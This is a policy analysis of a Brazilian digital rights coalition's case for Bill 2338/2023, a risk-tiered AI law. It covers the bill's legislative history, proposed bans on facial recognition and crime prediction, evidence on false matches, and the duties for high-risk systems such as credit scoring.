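# Coalizão Direitos na Rede's case for a rights-based, risk-tiered AI law in Brazil

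## Why the coalition wants binding rules instead of principles

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, "Rights on the Net Coalition") is a digital rights network of more than 50 Brazilian civil society and academic organisations. Its members helped shape Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law that sets out rights and duties online, and its 2018 general data protection law (LGPD). The coalition, which then had 51 members, cited this work when it wrote to the Senate about AI (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2022). Since 2020 it has argued that Congress should pass a binding AI law that prohibits some uses, puts strict duties on other risky ones, and gives the people affected enforceable rights.

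Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) supports Bill 2338 (PL 2338/2023), with reservations. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. CDR's reasons are easiest to understand from the earlier bill it opposed.

### From Bill 21/2020 to Bill 2338

The deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced Bill 21/2020 in February 2020. The Chamber passed it under an urgency procedure on 29 September 2021, in a version by Luísa Canziani, the rapporteur (the legislator who writes the text for a vote). The bill was still mostly a list of principles. According to The Brazilian Report (2023), senators worried that it was moving too fast and was not robust enough. In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement, chaired by Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, with Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur.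 After public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists, the commission published its draft on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. CDR issued a letter supporting the bill that June and a technical note in August that praised it and proposed changes. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) wrote the note for the coalition at LAPIN, a member organisation that studies internet policy.

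Bill 2338 sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do to people's lives and fundamental rights. It would prohibit uses that pose excessive risk. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would stay legal but carry the strictest duties, and all other uses would carry lighter ones. Before releasing a system, a company or public body would do a preliminary assessment to determine its tier. High-risk systems would also need an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents their possible effects on rights and the measures taken to reduce harm. The bill would also give rights to anyone subject to a system's output, whether or not they chose to use it. The data protection authority, ANPD, would have the central role in supervision, and fines could reach R$50 million, which The Rio Times converts to about $8.9 million.

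The Senate text came out of hard bargaining. In November 2024 the National Confederation of Industry asked for changes, and the rapporteur removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' part in drafting impact assessments. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation speaking for itself and not for CDR, publicly objected to what it saw as a dilution of the bill. An opinion article in Brasil de Fato late that month accused the federal government of helping to dismantle the proposal. Brasil de Fato (2024) counted nearly 200 amendments filed by senators before the Senate's special committee approved the text, and amendment numbers in the Senado Federal's official log had reached 244 by the day of the floor vote.

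The Chamber has had the bill for almost two years. Its special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) catalogued, and in August 2025 CDR sent the committee two short briefs, one on risk tiers and one on rights. At the start of June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June Motta postponed the vote because the text by the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was unfinished and progress depended on prior talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The talks matter because the bill began in the Senate, so under the constitution any changes the Chamber makes go back to senators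 for a final decision.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) presented as a regulatory vacuum for companies. On 1 October Senado Notícias's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. On 5 November, after the elections, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still placed the bill in the Chamber. By 4 December the Chamber had passed a different technology bill, which could put five large American companies under special antitrust rules, according to The Rio Times's *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

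### What a law of principles leaves out

Suppose a recruitment program rejects a woman's job application, and she suspects that it marks women down. Bill 21/2020 included non-discrimination among its principles, but CDR objects that it gave her no workable procedure for exercising a right against the employer and no enforcement structure to turn to. Nor did it require anyone to study the program's effects in advance, so there might be no document showing how it treats women. If she went to court, she would probably have to prove that someone was at fault. Azevedo and colleagues add that the bill did not try to eliminate discriminatory or excessively dangerous uses of the technology, so even the worst systems would have stayed legal until somebody won a case against them.

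These gaps make each other worse. Azevedo and colleagues describe how hard it is for a victim to prove fault when a system behaves unpredictably and is so complex that its own developers struggle to explain it. Proving fault is even harder if nobody had to keep records. An impact assessment creates evidence, an authority can demand to see it, and a right to an explanation gives the person a reason to ask. Without these, a principle of fairness depends on a private individual working out, from outside, what happened inside someone else's software.

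CDR is right that making fault the default favoured developers, but the default would not have governed every case. Article 6, item VI, was a guideline for future rules on liability, and it required fault "unless the law provides otherwise". Brazil's consumer code already provides otherwise in a large area of law by making suppliers liable without fault for defective products and services. A bank customer would therefore have been in a stronger legal position than the job applicant, who has bought nothing from the employer.

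Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) also objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and too subjective to settle which products the law covers. The definition depended on a system's ability to learn to "perceive and interpret" its environment and interact with it. A vague definition is harder for a company to work with than a vague principle, because the definition determines whether the company has any duties at all. Businesses that want legal certainty should therefore share CDR's objection.

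The coalition also supports principles. Bill 2338 as introduced had ten "foundations" and twelve principles, and Azevedo and colleagues wanted to add three more: the protection of children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups; the ethical and responsible use of AI; and the protection of cultural diversity. Some of their other edits show what they think a principle is for. They proposed to rewrite the item on transparency so that it covered a system's whole life cycle and stated its purpose, which was to provide enough information to hold someone responsible. They also wanted a principle of vulnerability, under which the law would presume that an individual facing an automated decision is the weaker party, while a company would have to show its weakness case by case. That presumption would change who must prove what, so it would function partly as a rule. The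 proposals on ethical use and cultural diversity have no such mechanism and are open to the same complaint that CDR makes about Bill 21/2020.

### The harms CDR cites

CDR thinks duties are needed because AI is already harming people. Azevedo and colleagues point to reports of wrongful arrests in Brazil after facial recognition errors, and to discrimination in models that decide who gets credit. They also cite the American study *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, and best on lighter-skinned men, with error rates of at most 0.8%. Azevedo and colleagues note that 47% of Brazilians described themselves as mixed-race (*pardo*) and 9.1% as black in 2021. If the pattern carried over to Brazil, the errors would fall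 on the majority of the population.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software products from 2018 could identify the gender of a face, which is a different task from matching a face to a police watchlist. The wrongful arrests are more relevant, but the note's source for them is a campaign against facial recognition, and its source for the credit cases is a book about algorithmic racism, so the evidence shows that such harms happen but not how often. That is enough to answer anyone who calls the risks hypothetical, but it is weaker support for one law covering every sector, since a legislator could accept all of it and conclude that Brazil needs one statute on police use of facial recognition and another on credit.

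CDR argues that a general law need not treat a music recommender like a hiring tool, because under a tiered structure the heaviest duties fall only on those who create the most risk. This works to the extent that the tiers match the actual risks. If the high-risk list is too long, ordinary products face duties their risks don't justify, and if it is too short, or companies can classify themselves out of it, dangerous systems escape the strictest duties. A law of principles avoids this problem only by leaving judges to draw the line later, case by case.

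### Where voluntary codes fit

The main alternative to statutory duties is self-regulation, in which companies or their associations write codes of practice and commit to following them. Senators scheduled a hearing on self-regulation for 4 September 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024).

CDR accepts such codes as a supplement to the law but objects to rewarding companies merely for signing one. Under Bill 2338 as introduced, joining a code could count as a sign of good faith, which the authority would consider when setting penalties. CDR wants companies to receive that benefit only if they show that they meet the legal requirements and have made real efforts to apply the code. Otherwise, a firm could sign a code drafted by its own trade association, change nothing in its products, and cite its signature to seek a smaller fine.

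Taken literally, the first half of the condition is puzzling, because a company that has met every legal requirement has no penalty to reduce. It makes more sense if it applies to a company that generally complied but failed in one instance. A recruiter that had assessed its software, kept its records and trained its staff under the code could then ask for leniency over one missed deadline, but one that had only signed the code could not. A final text would need to spell this out, or companies would have little reason to write codes.

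Bill 21/2020 gave industry practice a bigger role. The same guideline that made fault the default directed the state to consider how developers could show compliance through "reasonable efforts" in line with international standards and the market's best practices. Industry practice would thus have helped determine what counted as fault. In CDR's scheme, the statute sets the minimum, and a code can earn credit only for going beyond it.

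### The cost to innovation

Hardly anyone in this debate now argues for no law. IAB, the Brazilian Bar Institute, considers the need for a legal framework beyond question. It fears that lawmakers will act before they understand the subject, or end up "blocking technological innovation through excessive regulation", and it wants a broad public debate to mature first. CDR made much the same demand in 2022, when it complained that the Chamber had rushed Bill 21/2020 through. After a commission of jurists, two years of Senate work and 12 more hearings in the Chamber, it is hard to say that Brazil is legislating in haste. But the technology has changed too, and a statute with fixed lists can become outdated. That is the best reason to prefer broad principles and a regulator that can act quickly, and CDR's model needs a way to revise its lists if it is to remain workable.

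Shortly before the Senate vote, a group of business associations, including the software companies' association ABES, warned that the bill's copyright requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", the Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. Technology firms did most of their lobbying on the bill through such associations. Their sharpest warning was therefore about paying for training data, which is a separate issue from risk tiers and the rights of affected people. CDR's earlier position on training data was close to the firms' position.

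In its 2022 submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) asked the jurists to keep and widen a clause of Bill 21/2020 that let developers train systems on copyrighted works. It wanted this at least for research, development and innovation, and argued that extracting information from a work does not compete with the work. It cited the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who used photographs of a parasite to train an algorithm that recognises it through an ordinary microscope. CDR wrote that finding and paying the owner of every photograph could have made the project unviable. This position makes it hard to dismiss the coalition as hostile to Brazilian AI. A deputy could also vote for the tiers and rights while rejecting the copyright chapter.

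In another part of CDR's reply on costs, Azevedo and colleagues argue that regulation gives companies legal certainty and a better reputation. The claim about legal certainty gets some unexpected support from Startupi, an outlet for the start-up sector, which treated the postponement of the vote as a burden on business. With the bill stalled, companies had no general framework to plan around, yet they still had to adapt quickly to strict rules from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign.

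CDR also points to the bill's exemption for research and testing before release. A university group or a start-up can build and test a prototype without taking on the duties of a high-risk system. This answers the claim that the law would stop Brazilians from experimenting. The exemption is less help to a small firm once it releases a product. If the product screens job applicants, the firm faces much the same assessment as a large competitor and has less revenue to pay for it. Whether that cost is acceptable depends on how demanding the assessment is in practice, and neither side has given a reliable figure for Brazil.

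### Whether existing law already binds AI

A stronger objection is that Brazil already has rules. The LGPD applies to any AI system that processes personal data. It lets people request a review of decisions that a company made solely by automated means, and if the company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The consumer code adds liability without fault, and judges can shift the burden of proof onto the supplier. On this view, Congress should fund and direct the enforcement of these laws, and a new statute would mostly add paperwork.

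CDR developed its reply most fully for competition law. Pricing algorithms can converge on a common price without any manager ordering it or even knowing about it. A company can then deny fault by blaming the software, and CDR concluded that traditional competition rules seem insufficient as they stand. It asked for objective criteria for infringements that involve AI, and for limits built into the design of such systems. The same problem can arise in other areas of law, because older laws often depend on identifying a human decision, and automated systems can cause the same harm without one.

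In the same passage, however, Coalizão Direitos na Rede conceded that Brazilian competition law has open-ended provisions that could cover the new cases, and that regulations below statute level could supply the missing detail. This is close to the other side's recommendation that a competent regulator fill in broad norms. The coalition's reasoning about markets therefore supports more precise rules but does not show that they must come from a new AI law.

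The case for a new statute is stronger where the older laws do not apply. The LGPD excludes data processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation, so most of it does not apply to the wrongful arrests that CDR puts near the front of its argument. The consumer code does not cover job applicants or people whom the police stop after a false match, because they are not consumers. Both laws also apply mainly once a system is in use, while CDR wants duties that begin before release.

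Deputies have meanwhile started to add to existing law. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, with transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee backed Bill 6706/25, which would amend the Marco Civil to state that data protection rules also cover the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Supporters of the LGPD objection can fairly answer that the second bill only confirms what the law already means. The consumer bill is harder for them to explain, because it includes several of the tools that CDR wants from Bill 2338. A law framed around consumers would still offer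 little to a rejected applicant or a person under arrest.

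## Which uses the coalition wants prohibited

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) reserves prohibition for harm that is hard to undo. A rejected job applicant can ask for a review and may still get the job, but a night in a cell after a false face match cannot be undone. Under the test Azevedo and colleagues set in 2023, a ban is justified when a system violates fundamental rights outright and its risks are difficult to avoid, reduce or compensate. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, CDR's August 2025 brief on risk tiers, bases the decision on whether the possible benefits are too small to make up for the possible harm. The later test is easier to contest, because evidence that a camera network catches dangerous fugitives now counts in the network's favour.

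### CDR's list and Article 13

Article 13 of the Senate text already prohibits much of what CDR wants prohibited, though often with conditions.

| Use | CDR in 2023 | Senate text | CDR in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification in public security | Ban, live and retrospective | Ban on live remote identification in public spaces, with four exceptions | Same ban for public security, no exceptions |
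| Predicting that a person will offend | Ban | Ban, but some profiling by administrative authorities is high risk | Ban, including that profiling |
| Analytical studies of crime | Ban | High risk | High risk, with safeguards |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | High risk | Ban in public or semi-open places, except in clinical use |
| Social scoring by public bodies | Ban | Ban if illegitimate or disproportionate | No change |
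| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal systems | Ban | No change |
| Manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Ban | Ban if that is the system's purpose | Ban whatever the purpose |

The Senate text bans autonomous weapons without conditions, as CDR had asked. An earlier draft, from April 2024, prohibited them only if they lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or would break humanitarian law. That May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") and four other groups asked senators to delete those conditions, arguing in a joint submission that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to machines. They also pointed out that the draft exempted national defence from the whole law. If the final law keeps that exemption, the ban will apply to the police but not the armed forces.

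In the same submission, the coalition asked senators to prohibit the development and distribution of banned systems as well as their use. Article 13 now covers development but omits distribution, so a company that only resells a foreign product could argue that the ban does not apply to it.

The ban on social scoring covers only public bodies that rank people with a universal score to decide their access to goods, services and public policies, and only when the ranking is "illegitimate or disproportionate". CDR has left this wording unchallenged since 2023, although it allows a government to argue that its score is proportionate.

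CDR wants the list of prohibited uses to be open to additions as the technology changes, but not to removals.

### Purpose or effect

In Article 13, the phrase *com o propósito de* ("with the purpose of") introduces the first group of bans, which covers four purposes: inducing people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or rights; exploiting vulnerabilities to do so; assessing someone's risk of committing a crime; and enabling material that depicts the sexual abuse of children. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the phrase deleted because a developer's intention is subjective and hard to prove. It gives the example of a tool that can generate child abuse material but wasn't built to do so. The tool would not be banned, and its developer would have less reason to install safeguards.

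The argument is convincing for manipulation. Suppose a betting app's software is set only to increase playing time, and it learns to send its offers to people with a gambling problem. They lose the same money whether or not a manager intended it. The Senate text is also inconsistent, since the item on vulnerabilities refers to a system's "objective or effect" while the words above it require a purpose.

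Deleting the phrase creates a different problem, because CDR's version would prohibit systems that "enable" the production of abuse material. A determined user can get many general image generators to produce it, so the ban, read literally, would cover those generators however good their filters were. Article 13's first paragraph, which CDR would keep, already provides part of a better answer by requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses of their systems. A ban on releasing a tool without reasonable safeguards against foreseeable abuse would address CDR's example and leave well-protected products legal.

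CDR's redraft also limits the general ban on manipulation to "subliminal techniques", a phrase the Senate dropped from earlier versions of the bill. This wording could protect people less than the Senate's, because a chatbot that openly talks a user into a dangerous diet, for example, uses no subliminal technique.

### The four exceptions for live facial recognition

Live remote biometric identification mostly means cameras that compare each passing face with a database. Article 13 prohibits it in spaces open to the public, except for:

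- a criminal investigation or trial, if a judge has authorised it in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- a search for crime victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
- a person caught in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
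- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

CDR argues that these exceptions make the ban ineffective because they legalise much of what Brazilian police already do. The last exception is the broadest, since a city that checks every passer-by against a list of outstanding warrants can say that it is enforcing warrants. None of the exceptions prevents the system from scanning everyone in the area, as the joint submission of 2024 argued about nearly identical ones.

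The coalition also complains of a "normative limbo". The Senate put live identification in the top risk tier but permitted some uses without assigning them to another tier or setting governance rules for them. So a company that screens job applicants would have clearer duties than a police force that scans a railway station. A sentence declaring every permitted use high risk would close much of this gap.

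"Limbo" is a little too strong, though, because Article 13 requires these uses to be proportionate and strictly necessary, places them under judicial control, and calls for the responsible official to review the software's inference. The coalition itself, along with the campaign, signed Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), which maintains that the LGPD's principles still apply to police work. But Article 13 does not require a police force to test its system before using it or to publish its errors.

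The AI bill as introduced in 2023 allowed live identification only under a specific federal law, but the Senate removed that condition. Deputies have since written such a law separately, as Bill 1828/23. It would permit facial recognition in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings while prohibiting "mass surveillance", according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). Searching for a missing person would require a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and an auditable record. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) shows that the bill passed from the Chamber to the Senate, where it was awaiting referral on 1 September. Bill 1828/23 would supply some of the rules CDR finds missing, but it would also allow a practice CDR wants to end.

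CDR's demand has narrowed. The coalition decided to launch the campaign, which began in June 2022 (IHU, 2023). The secretariat sent the Senate's jurists Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento* (2022), which called for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. In 2023 the coalition still wanted to prohibit both live identification and retrospective identification, which means running a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's security video, through a database after the event. In its 2025 brief, CDR seeks a ban only on live identification and gives no reason for leaving out stored images, which can also lead police to the wrong person. CDR may have worked from the Senate's clause, which covers only live systems.

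The brief's wording is also narrower than the Senate's because it adds "for public security purposes". A shopping centre that identified its customers in real time would fall under the Senate's ban but perhaps not under CDR's.

The December 2025 statement was milder still. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had called the Senate text "too restrictive" and defended facial recognition as necessary for public security. The signatories called such surveillance unconstitutional but asked for "control mechanisms and limitations", which a strict licensing system could satisfy. Some people in the coalition would accept less than a ban. André Fernandes, director of the member institute IP.rec, told Brasil de Fato in December 2024 that facial recognition should be restricted to cases with a legal basis and court authorisation.

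### The evidence on police cameras

CESeC, a Brazilian research centre on public security, produced two of the studies behind CDR's demand: a 2024 study of the transparency and accountability of facial recognition projects, and a 2025 national survey. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber's AI committee in September 2025, Nunes counted 442 projects and 87 million people potentially under surveillance. Those figures measure how far the technology has spread, not its errors.

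The known errors are serious. In April 2025 a camera at a São Paulo health clinic mistook an 80-year-old man for a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. In Sergipe, the system mistook one woman for someone else twice at the same event, and she wet herself in fear during one of the stops. Officers also led an innocent football fan out of a packed stadium in Sergipe, and the state then stopped using its system. In Rio de Janeiro, police took a public servant from a conference on racial equality to the police station after a false match. In each case officers acted on a false alert, so having a person involved did not prevent the harm.

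False alerts can outnumber correct ones even when a system is rarely wrong about any one face. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people pass a camera and 50 of them are wanted. If the system detects 90% of the wanted people and falsely matches 0.1% of the others, it produces 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 69% of its alerts point to the wrong person. Police in Wales tried face scanning at more than a dozen public events, and Azevedo and colleagues cite one trial in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts were false.

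The errors may also fall unevenly. If the false match rate were ten times as high for one half of that crowd as for the other, people in the higher-rate half would account for about 91 of the 100 false alerts. A 2019 test by the American standards agency NIST is more relevant to police cameras than *Gender Shades*. It found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others, although some of the most accurate showed little difference. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) gives the same range in its report on the survey CESeC carried out with Brazil's federal public defenders.

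Better software weakens this part of CDR's case. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system that London's police use. At the recommended setting and with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system found 89% of the people it should have and falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate the imaginary crowd would set off about 17 false alerts instead of 100, and most alerts would be right. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, though looser settings produced more false matches for Black people. Brazilian forces would have to show that their own products, settings and watchlists perform as well. Nunes told deputies that studies from 2025 still find bias despite technical progress.

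The police can also point to the arrests made with São Paulo's Smart Sampa cameras, which the city government tallies publicly, and the same technology can help find missing children. CDR's side answers with a CESeC difference-in-differences study, which compared changes in crime in places with and without the cameras to separate their effect from general crime trends. It found no significant effect from the cameras, which cost R$10 million a month. This undercuts any promise of a safer city, but it does not show that the arrests were worthless. The cameras could catch fugitives without changing the overall crime rate, and the study could have missed a small effect.

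The coalition adds that Bahia has spent R$600 million on facial recognition since 2019, which O Panóptico, a CESeC project, estimates could have bought 1,500 ambulances. The comparison is a fair objection to the system's cost, but a cheaper system would overcome it.

All this makes a strong case against scanning crowds for anyone with a warrant, which produces false alerts every day and may involve a long list of wanted people. The case is weaker against searching one station for a missing child for a few hours, because the list contains one face and an officer can check every alert. CDR's best reply is that the brief search requires the same cameras as permanent scanning, and once a city has paid for them it will want to use them. Whether to accept the exception therefore depends on how much one trusts judges and regulators to keep it small. The CESeC survey recommends controls, which O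 Jacaré lists as a specific national law, standard protocols that respect due process, and regular independent audits. Nunes called a general ban the most responsible course, but also set out conditions for any exceptional use.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 13 prohibits systems intended to estimate people's risk of offending from their traits or past behaviour. Yet the Senate's high-risk list permits administrative authorities to predict offences by profiling individuals, which appears to be the same activity. CDR wants to move that item to the prohibited list.

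The coalition has changed its position on a related use, police searches of large datasets for crime patterns. In 2023 Azevedo and colleagues wanted to ban this too, and argued that listing such uses as high risk amounted to approving them. The 2025 brief accepts it as high risk if police anonymise the data beforehand where possible and respect the data protection principles of purpose, adequacy, necessity and non-discrimination. This would let an analyst study burglaries by street and hour. But "where possible" gives police considerable discretion, and police using a map built on biased arrest records can keep patrolling the same poor neighbourhoods even if the map contains no names.

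CDR's argument for banning the prediction of individual behaviour relies on the American case of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Fernandes recalled that a Wisconsin judge used its score in 2013 when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

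Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It said that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a score meant the same thing for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot be fair in both senses when two groups have different recorded reoffending rates.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first and 300 in the second reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the second, it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 others, so it wrongly flags only about 17% of the 700 people who do not reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but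 people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

Azevedo and colleagues say that COMPAS rated Black people more likely to reoffend than white people even though statistics proved the contrary. That overstates ProPublica's finding, which was that error rates differed between the two groups. Recorded reoffending was higher among the Black defendants, though such records also reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Northpointe's defence does not help the people who were wrongly rated likely to reoffend.

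CDR's better argument, which does not depend on the statistics, is that using a personality score to punish people violates the principle that criminal law should punish them for their actions. This is persuasive for sentencing but less so for bail or parole, where judges have to predict behaviour with or without software. There, CDR would need to show that the software makes judges' predictions worse or harder to challenge.

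### Reading emotions from faces

CDR objects to emotion recognition on the grounds that it does not work. Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what someone feels. People often do not scowl when angry, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. CDR adds that expressions vary between cultures, and compares the technology to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise born criminals by their features.

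The Senate text treats emotion recognition as high risk. An impact assessment can reduce some harms, but it cannot make faces a reliable guide to emotion, so on CDR's evidence a ban makes more sense for any system that sorts people by their supposed mood. In 2023 the coalition opposed a duty to tell people when such a system was being used on them, because the duty implied that the system was legal.

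The 2025 brief exempts clinical use if the purpose is therapeutic, the patient gives informed consent and a person supervises directly. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology has no scientific basis, since a face is no easier to read in a clinic. It is easier to defend on grounds of harm, because a patient can refuse and a therapist can ask whether the reading is right.

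CDR's ban also applies only in "public or semi-open" places, a phrase that will need a definition. The 2024 joint submission cited reports of emotion monitoring in schools in Paraná, and a school could argue that a classroom is neither public nor semi-open.

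## How high-risk systems would be identified, assessed and audited

Most of the systems that worry CDR would stay legal, so much of the protection in Bill 2338 depends on its high-risk tier. If a program ranks applicants for university places, for example, someone has to recognise that it is high risk, study how it could harm applicants, and let outsiders review that study. The Senate made the initial check of a system's risk level optional, and CDR wants it to be compulsory.

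### The preliminary assessment

*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) required suppliers to determine every AI system's risk tier before release and to keep a record of this check, even if it found that the system was not high risk. The authority could reclassify the system, order an impact assessment, and penalise a supplier whose check was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

Article 12 of the Senate text says only that a company "may" do a preliminary assessment. This counts as good practice and can earn the company benefits, such as priority in later conformity procedures. In *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, Senator Jesus proposed adding the words "of a voluntary nature" to make clear that the assessment is optional.

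The law would count the admissions program as high risk because of what it does, even if the check is optional and its maker skips it. But without a record of the check, the authority has to find the program itself, and the company can say it didn't realise which duties applied. Firms that expect a high-risk result may therefore prefer not to check, although those that expect a low-risk result gain from doing so.

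The wording of later articles could make this worse. Oliveira, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed requiring suppliers and developers to carry out an impact assessment whenever the preliminary assessment found high risk. Pacheco's bill used the same trigger but made the preliminary assessment compulsory. If the preliminary assessment were optional, this trigger would let a company avoid the impact assessment by skipping the preliminary one.

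New York City has taken a similar approach to hiring software. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated tools, but they largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them.

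Coalizão Direitos na Rede would oblige every "AI agent" to do the check, a term that covers organisations that use a system as well as those that develop or supply it. This makes sense for general-purpose tools, because the maker of a text generator may not know that a university is using it to grade admission essays.

CDR's proposal would let small firms do a simpler preliminary assessment, but they would owe the same duties as large firms once they released a high-risk system. The coalition argues that small firms could otherwise keep developing high-risk products under lighter rules and then sell themselves to large groups. However, its redraft also lets regulators waive the preliminary assessment entirely, and gives small companies and start-ups as examples. A start-up with a waiver might never find out that its product was high risk. Ruling out waivers for anything close to the high-risk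 list would fix this.

### What the high-risk list covers

In 2022 Coalizão Direitos na Rede described two ways to define high risk: a fixed list of sectors and uses, or a case-by-case decision based on a series of questions about each system. The bill combines them, with a list in Article 14 and criteria for adding to it in Article 15.

The high-risk list includes safety devices in water and electricity networks, autonomous vehicles, and selection processes such as university entrance exams, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* adds health care and the administration of justice. Translation tools and virtual assistants would probably not be on the list.

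CDR wants regulators to be able to add uses to the high-risk category as the technology changes. Under Article 16, regulators would first have to allow public participation and analyse the likely effects of each addition. Sector agencies would settle the technical details in their own markets, and the central authority would keep their decisions consistent. Affected industries could comment, and regulators could set a transition period.

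Companies may still object that they cannot plan around a list that grows. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wants clear rules that protect rights without holding back innovation. Pacheco's bill gave some grounds for concern, since meeting any one of nine criteria was enough to justify adding a system to the list. Some criteria were fairly specific, such as whether the harm would be hard to reverse or a similar system had caused damage before. Another covered systems that could negatively affect people's rights or their use of a service, which describes almost any software that makes decisions about people.

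The procedure in Article 16 partly answers this objection, because a company would get notice and a chance to argue its case. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) records that the federal audit court, TCU, warned Congress against excessive or premature regulation but recommended flexible rules that can keep pace with the technology. That advice gives CDR some support, because a list that only Congress could amend would be harder to reconcile with it. Additions would be more predictable if regulators had to show that the likely harm is serious, whichever criterion they use.

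### Credit scores

Pacheco's list included systems that rate people's credit or their capacity to take on debt. The Senate text omits them, and CDR wants them restored. CDR cites studies showing a high risk of unfair discrimination and argues that people often need credit to exercise other rights.

Lenders would have to pay for assessments and update them as their models changed, and they could pass the cost on to borrowers. They can also point to Brazil's 2011 law on credit histories, which bars databases from holding sensitive information such as ethnic origin. It also lets people ask about the main criteria behind a score and request a review of an automated decision.

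A model can disadvantage Black borrowers without data on anyone's race, for example by relying on where people live. Someone refused a loan sees only their own result, and detecting the pattern requires comparing many borrowers, which is a good reason to require testing in advance. However, a lender that holds no data on race cannot easily test for racial disparities, and CDR's brief does not address this problem. Regulators would have to approve a method, such as using a separate sample of volunteers.

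The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as high risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The same exemption in Brazil would spare banks some of the cost without weakening CDR's argument about loans.

### Recommendation systems

The other item CDR wants restored covers large-scale, heavily automated systems that recommend or distribute online content to maximise the time people spend on a service. They would be high risk only if they could pose significant risks to free expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. The item was not in Pacheco's bill but appeared during the Senate's work, and three amendments proposed removing internet applications from the list, according to the rapporteur's report in the Senado Federal's records. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, also deleted a related criterion at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported. It would have required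 regulators to consider risks to the integrity of information, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism.

Opponents can say that this is indirect platform regulation. CDR insists that it is not, and argues that an AI law has to cover platforms' automated systems because platforms rely heavily on AI. The denial is only partly convincing, because the item applies only to internet platforms. Still, high-risk status would require a company to study and reduce the effects of its ranking system, but not to remove particular posts.

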